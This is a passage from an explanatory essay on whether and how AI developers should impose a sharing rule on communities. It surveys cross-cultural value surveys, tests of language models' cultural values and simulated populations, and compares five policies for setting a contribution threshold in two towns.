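| Raz | Allowed | Allowed if the rule serves people's own reasons | Allowed if an authority that meets Raz's conditions does it |
| Rawls | Allowed | Governments should not do this to decent societies | Not allowed, since force is only for grave abuses |
| Decolonial critics | Allowed if both sides learn from each other | Suspect where people depend on the aid | Not allowed |
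| Universalists | Allowed | Allowed to end a serious wrong | Allowed only to end a serious wrong |

Every view allows the foundation to offer the villagers the rule, as long as the offer is honest. The foundation would have to tell them that an AI system designed the rule from British and American choices, and say whether anyone had tried it in a place like theirs. Without this information, the villagers could not judge whether the rule was likely to benefit them.

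The views differ most on conditional aid. Rawls thought that liberal governments should not pay other societies to become more liberal, because self-determination is an important good and such payments can look coercive. He did not object to private citizens raising money for this purpose, or to a society requesting funds for its own reforms. Making aid conditional on a village adopting HCRM raises the same concern about pressure, even though HCRM would not necessarily make the village more liberal.

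Read literally, Rawls would therefore allow a private foundation to do what a government should not. But he was writing about relations between societies, and a large company can put more pressure on people than a small state can. If most traders in a country sell through one online platform, they can formally refuse a new rule for sharing its fees, but those who refuse lose their living.

The purpose of the condition also matters. A donor who pays for a pump can reasonably ask the village to maintain it and publish accounts, since otherwise the money may be wasted. Requiring a particular formula for dividing the benefits is harder to justify if other formulas would keep the pump running just as well.

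Conditions also make people's agreement harder to interpret. A village that accepts HCRM because it needs water has not shown that it likes the rule. It may abandon the rule once the pump is paid for, which would fail Mill's requirement that people be willing to keep an institution standing.

Of these views, only Mill's defense of foreign rule gives much support to imposing HCRM from abroad, and few people would accept that defense today. Universalists may sometimes justify force to end a serious wrong, but ending a wrong doesn't require one particular sharing formula. A national government has a better claim to impose the rule than a foreign company does, especially if citizens can vote the government out. The Chinese participants who contributed more when experimenters imposed a fine show that people may follow a rule they did not choose, but their compliance doesn't prove that whoever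 imposes a rule has legitimate authority.

Montesquieu writes that in Rome and Athens the senate's decrees had the force of law for a year and became permanent only if the people ratified them. Similar terms would suit a rule offered to a village. The village could adopt HCRM for one season, and the rule would lapse unless the villagers voted to keep it, so nobody would have to campaign to get rid of it. The voters, including those whose neighbors used to punish them for giving too much, would by then have some experience of the rule.

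## How should AI developers collect and use values that differ between cultures?

A developer needs to know what people want from a rule before offering it to them. In recent years, AI companies and nonprofits have asked tens of thousands of people about their values, mostly to decide how chatbots should behave. They have recorded many differences between countries but have rarely changed a system's behavior because of them.

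### What developers have collected

The best-known early project was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million choices from people in 233 countries and territories, and identified three broad clusters of countries with different priorities. They recorded these differences but did not program a car to follow them.

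Six years later, the PRISM dataset recorded 1,500 people's choices among chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that only 1 percent of PRISM's 27,172 comparisons were in a language other than English.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had edited to express different values. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss could talk about the support of faith, and another could say that healing takes time.

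On average, people in all five countries preferred answers near the middle, but individuals within each country differed widely. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave much more similar answers. In English, they nearly always favored secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

It is hard to learn people's values by asking them to compare a model's answers when those answers all express similar values. If all four answers are secular, a religious person's choice reveals nothing about their religious values. When four answers were sampled in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. It also made it possible to train models towards a chosen set of values, which had barely worked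 with the usual answers. Another language model picked the preferred answers in that test, so the test measured what a model can learn from varied options, not what real people would have chosen.

Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. The team released this dataset, Community Alignment, for other researchers. The dataset records differences between countries, but Zhang and colleagues report no product that changed because of those differences.

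OpenAI changed the rules for its models in response to public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

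OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants broadly supported and postponed or rejected others. It did not ask participants to check the final proposals. It left the "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone" for later research, so differences between countries did not change the system.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the reasons behind people's preferences. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to leave out religious commentary.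 The shorter list has neither, so a developer who used only that list would not know that people disagreed.

In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria predicted which answer a given person preferred a little over 60 percent of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. A summary of a crowd's values can therefore predict its combined ranking fairly well but predict individual members' preferences poorly.

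The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asks broader questions in its Global Dialogues, which are structured online discussions about AI. According to CIP's *2024 Annual Report*, the pilot put forty questions to 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of traditional methods. Later rounds covered trust, jobs, emotional support and whether AI might be conscious. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55 percent of people trust AI chatbots, but only about 34 percent trust the companies that make them. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, says that people in Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea that AI is conscious, while people in Southern Europe were more open to it.

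The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that organizations including Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the results to test assumptions and plan evaluations. It also says that evaluations built from public input influenced how developers tuned and released models, but it doesn't name a model that changed or describe one that now behaves differently in different countries.

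CIP's project in India, Samiksha, is closer to local use. With the data company Karya and Microsoft Research, CIP collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 Indian languages and over 100,000 human ratings of models' answers, on subjects such as health, farming and law. A government can use these ratings to see which model gives useful advice to Indian farmers, but they are less informative about what those farmers value.

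Other recent projects have covered either fewer countries or fewer kinds of decision. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports on 23,404 people, all from the UK and the USA, who compared 28 language models. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* (Boy, 2025) describes views on AI that the United Nations Development Programme gathered in 16 countries, partly through national consultations.

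| Project | People | Countries | What happened to differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 15,000 in the survey, 3,603 for the dataset | 5 | Researchers recorded and published them |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 | 19 | OpenAI left them for later and acted on shared preferences |
| CoVal | The same study | 19 | The full version keeps conflicting views, and the short one drops many |
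| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 per round | 50 to 70 per round | CIP reports them, and says developers used the results |
| Samiksha | Workers across India | 1 | Researchers use local ratings to test models |

OpenAI adapts its product to some countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods. Those adjustments are based on how Estonian schools teach, not on a survey of what Estonians value.

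### What the answers measure

Translation is the most obvious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues paid professional translators, while OpenAI let people explain their choices in their own language but required them to read English. Requiring English avoids translating the prompts but excludes most people in many countries.

People can understand the same words differently even when the translation is perfect. Asked whether "low contributors" should lose their share, one person may picture a neighbor who gives nothing and another a neighbor who gives 40 percent, which makes their answers hard to compare. It is safer to describe a player who gave 3 coins out of 10 and ask everyone how much that player should receive. Researchers can then vary the number of coins to find each person's threshold.

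Careless summaries can distort results too. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37 percent of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and that 58 percent trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of the same year gives 58 percent, not 37, for nearly the same statement about decisions. People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it to make the politician's decisions.

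Who answers matters at least as much as what they read. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely samples in Global Dialogues match the world's population. For each group of people, let *p* be its share of the sample and *q* its share of the population. The score is

1 − ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

where Σ adds up the gaps for all the groups. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people live in rural areas but only 10 percent of a sample do. The gaps are 0.5 for rural people and 0.5 for urban people, so the score is 0.5, which means that half of the sample is in the wrong place.

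In Hadfield and Konya's audit, Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for representativeness by gender and 0.83 by continent, but only 0.34 by country, gender and age combined. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people could reach only 0.79 on the combined measure, because there are more than 2,600 such combinations. Evan Hadfield works at CIP, so the audit isn't independent, but CIP had little to gain from exaggerating these gaps.

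Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving some answers more weight. In the example, each rural answer would count as six answers and each urban answer as less than half of one. The result then depends heavily on a few people, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 265 from a random sample. On average, a round of Global Dialogues with about 1,075 people carried as much information as a random sample of only 189 people for results by country, gender and age, and 96 for results by country and by urban or rural residence.

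Weighting also can't add the views of people who never go online, or correct for differences between villagers who answer surveys and those who don't. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website for paid online tasks, and many of them were college students. A threshold based on their answers might suit people in a university town but anger people in a farming village in the same country.

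The World Values Survey, which recruits people through random sampling, covers fewer countries per round than Global Dialogues, about 40 compared with 59, so it scores lower on how well it represents the world. But each round has about 57,600 participants, an effective sample size of about 5,700 after weighting. A developer setting rules for one country needs many participants from that country. Global Dialogues averages about 18 per country in each round, so if it reports 60 percent for one country, the true figure could easily be 40 or 80 percent.

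Almost all of these projects also record what people say when nothing is at stake. In Koster and colleagues' experiment, players voted on rules that would then determine how much real money they received. People may approve of a strict threshold in a survey and vote against it after losing their own share. Incentives don't reveal a person's true values either. The students in Ertan and colleagues' experiment often punished generous contributors but never voted to allow it, so a developer would have inferred different values from their play than from their votes. For a sharing rule, votes by people who have tried it are the better guide, because they concern the rule itself and the voters know what it costs them.

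### Do language models have cultural values?

Developers also need to know which values a model already expresses. Researchers often give the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the results depend on how researchers ask the questions.

Researchers put 180 questions from international surveys to five leading models, sometimes reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the words of the answer. These changes didn't alter the meaning of the questions, but they often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of the differences between countries. A model might therefore look closer to Japan in one test and to Brazil in another only because the options were reversed.

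Indirect tests gave no more stable results. Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. When models had to explain their reasoning before rating the letters, their apparent preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural scales.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on a scale with no neutral option and also got a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. The ranking is therefore a weak basis for claims about deep values, though the model might still be biased and favor one country in a task that offers no neutral answer.

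Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. The models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as answers from different countries differed from each other. With software-optimized prompts, they still differed almost twice as much. On average, then, a developer who wanted to know what Nigerians think would have done better to use another country's survey results than to ask a model to answer as a Nigerian.

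The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may give more consistent answers. People's answers also change with the order and wording of questions. Developers should therefore repeat every test in several formats and trust a difference between countries only if it persists across them.

### Can simulated people fill the gaps?

Simulating villagers in fifteen countries takes an afternoon, which is much faster than recruiting them. Koster and colleagues trained their virtual players on thousands of recorded games, but researchers now often skip that training and tell a general language model to act as, say, a 40-year-old farmer in Peru.

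*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) argues that language models can represent non-Western populations in economic games. Most of the newer evidence is less encouraging and reveals two opposite errors.

Models can make countries seem too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' descriptions of different countries clustered near the middle of the scale. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that a model asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers like those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's, but not far enough. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes some of this loss of variation to the later stages of training, and found that further training on survey answers can also erase differences between cultures.

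The other error is to make the people within a country too similar. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found this by comparing simulated answers with the European Social Survey. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites research in which models overestimated how well demographic identity predicts real people's attitudes. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) calls the first error flattening and the second caricature. Caricature is especially harmful here because a simulated Athens in which everyone punishes generous people would leave out the many students there who never did.

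A simulation can score well on accuracy and still have these problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated respondents with simple predictors, such as a table of how people of the same age, sex and background had answered. On both an American survey and a 63-country survey, the simulated respondents predicted individuals' answers no better than the simple predictors did. A developer with enough data to build the table would gain nothing from the simulation.

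Games are a harder test because players react to each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models played a public goods game with and without punishment. The option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens among the people the models were supposed to imitate, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the simulated players. Some models punished high contributors, which looks like antisocial punishment. But being punished in one round had almost no effect on whether they punished in the next, so they showed no sign of revenge.

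Simulated players can also match people's results while behaving differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compares models with people in an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, who let players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Almost all the people moved to the group with sanctions, and they contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The best models did much the same. But people punished more often than they rewarded, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1, while every model rewarded more than it punished. A designer who looked only at contributions would think the simulation had worked, and might then use it to predict the effect of changing the punishment rules, which it would probably get wrong.

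The most promising results come from simulations that start with records of real play. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, used games run by Alsobay and colleagues. They had a language model write profiles of 3,691 players from 366 games, each with a different design. Another model then used the profiles to simulate 250 games with new players and 40 new designs.

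Each simulation's score measures how closely its spread of group earnings matched the real one. A score of 0 means the match was no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it was as close as a second sample of people would typically come.

| What the simulator knew about each player | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 |
| A background built from an American election survey | −8.7 |
| A persona written from a person's survey answers | 18.6 |
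| Every feature that the player's record supported | 62.5 |
| Only how sharply the player cut contributions after others behaved badly | 65.5 |

One well-chosen fact about a person's behavior was more useful than any general description of the person, and adding more facts brought no clear improvement. The most useful fact is close to the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and Gächter measured in Zurich, and this similarity helps explain why it still worked when the rules changed.

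However, profiles from one kind of game were much less useful in another, and sometimes made predictions worse than having no profile. Na and colleagues tested new designs and new people, but not a new country. To simulate a sharing rule in Muscat this way, researchers would first need to record people there playing similar games. The method therefore reduces the number of experiments but still requires local players.

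A developer could record a few games in each place, simulate hundreds of possible rules, and test the best handful on real people. Simulated players should not cast the deciding votes. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* likewise warns that simulated answers should never replace engagement with real communities.

### Five ways to set a threshold

Suppose a developer has good data and must act on it in an app that divides shared funds in two towns. Each member of a four-person group starts with 10 coins, the fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and anyone who gives less than a threshold gets nothing back.

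In the river town, the average person wants a threshold of 2 coins. In the hill town, the average is 6, and 60 percent of people also want a ceiling, compared with 10 percent in the river town. Anyone who gave more than the ceiling of 7 coins would also get nothing, so a member who gave 8 would end the round with only the 2 they had kept. The ceiling would also make cooperation less profitable for everyone, because four members who each give 7 coins end with 14.2 each, compared with 16 if they all give 10.

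| Policy | River town's threshold | Hill town's threshold | Does the hill town get its ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 4 | 4 | Only if its people greatly outnumber the river town's |
| Separate versions | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| A system that adapts to the user | Varies by group | Varies by group | In nearly half of its groups |
| A common core with local variation | 2 | 6 | No |
| A choice among tested rules | Decided by vote | Decided by vote | Only if it is on the list and wins |

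To use a single average, the developer needs comparable answers from both towns and must decide how much each town counts. If they count equally, the threshold is 4 coins. A river-town member who gives 3 coins then loses a share that most neighbors think was earned, and a hill-town member who gives 5 receives a share that most neighbors think is undeserved.

Averaging across all users protects generous members only if the relative sizes of the towns happen to favor them. If the towns are the same size, 35 percent of all users want the ceiling and it fails. If nine users in ten live in the hill town, 55 percent want it, and a majority vote would impose it on the river town, where nine people in ten object.

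Someone in either town could fairly complain that nobody asked for a threshold of 4, and that a common rule always requires people to give something up when their ideals differ. A defender of the common rule can reply that it is simple and treats equal contributions equally. It is also the only workable choice when people from both towns pay into the same fund.

Separate versions fit each town better but need far more data. The developer would need at least about 100 people chosen at random from the hill town to tell 60 percent support from an even split, so an online sample of 18 would be too small. If most of the sample were students, the developer would be applying students' values to everyone else and presenting them as the town's.

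This policy is the most dangerous one for generous members of the hill town. The majority gets the ceiling it wants, and the 40 percent who oppose it lose whatever protection the river town's votes gave them. The policy could also wrong people who have moved to the hill town or hold unusual views by treating them as typical residents.

The strongest argument against separate versions is that most disagreement lies within countries, so national versions would leave most of it unaddressed. But a rule for sharing a fund has to suit a group, and groups can differ more than surveys of individuals suggest. The developer could also make versions for smaller groups than countries, such as fishing cooperatives or housing associations, which may be a better unit because their members share a fund.

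Chatbot developers often prefer a system that adapts to each user, and for many purposes they are right. A person who wants religious comfort can have it without affecting a neighbor who doesn't. But in a shared fund, personal thresholds would reward members for claiming a low one. Someone who claimed to believe in a threshold of 1 coin would be paid for giving 1, while a stricter member who gave 5 might get nothing, so everyone would soon claim to believe in 1.

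The system would therefore have to adapt to the group, using a continuing record of what its members say and do. That record could expose people's finances and their opinions of their neighbors. If groups of four form at random in the hill town, 48 percent of them will have at least three members who want the ceiling, and a system that followed the majority would punish the fourth for generosity. A system that learned from behavior alone could punish generosity even where nobody approved of doing so.

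Members could also manipulate the system by giving little in early rounds to lower the threshold. The developer could reduce this risk by changing the threshold only between seasons, and only after asking the members. The system would then adapt to individuals only in ways that affect one person, such as the language of the app or how it explains a payout.

A developer using a common core fixes a few rules everywhere and lets the rest vary. Under the core rules, it might be that nobody loses a share for giving more, every member can see how the app calculated the payouts, and anyone can challenge a mistake. Each town would set its own threshold. The developer needs evidence of what people in different places agree on, which OpenAI looked for in its survey, and local data for everything else.

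OpenAI's localization policy sets fixed principles that rule out severe harms, such as persecution and mass surveillance, and protect users' privacy. Local versions of ChatGPT may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires the company to leave something out, it must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why.

If the developer adopts a common core of values, its app will not enforce the hill town's ceiling on giving. The 60 percent who want the ceiling may feel that a distant company has overruled them, and they can object that the supposedly universal core contains the developer's own values. That objection has force, because losing a few coins for being generous is not a grave abuse. But the developer can answer that it is deciding only what its own product will do, and the town remains free to run a ceiling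 without the app. A short core with published reasons would also be easier to challenge than values hidden in training data.

Finally, the developer could let each town choose among rules that the developer has already tested. This would require trial results for each rule from groups like those in the town, and a fair way to vote. Residents would compare what each rule had done, so the developer would not need to guess their ideals from a survey. The students studied by Ertan and colleagues and the players in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment both ended up choosing sanctions once they could compare them with the alternative.

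This policy could wrong people who lose the vote, and it could leave the whole town worse off if the vote fails, as happened when participants in Vollan and colleagues' study voted down a fine. Trying the ceiling for a season before voting would best protect generous members, since people who had earned 14.2 coins a round instead of 16 might change their minds. If a simple majority still wanted the ceiling, though, they could keep it. A developer that had also adopted a common core would leave the ceiling off the list.

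Whoever writes the list still has a lot of power. The developer can share that power by letting residents propose their own rules and testing them the same way it tests its own designs. HCRM would then be one of several candidates, and a rule written in the hill town could beat it.
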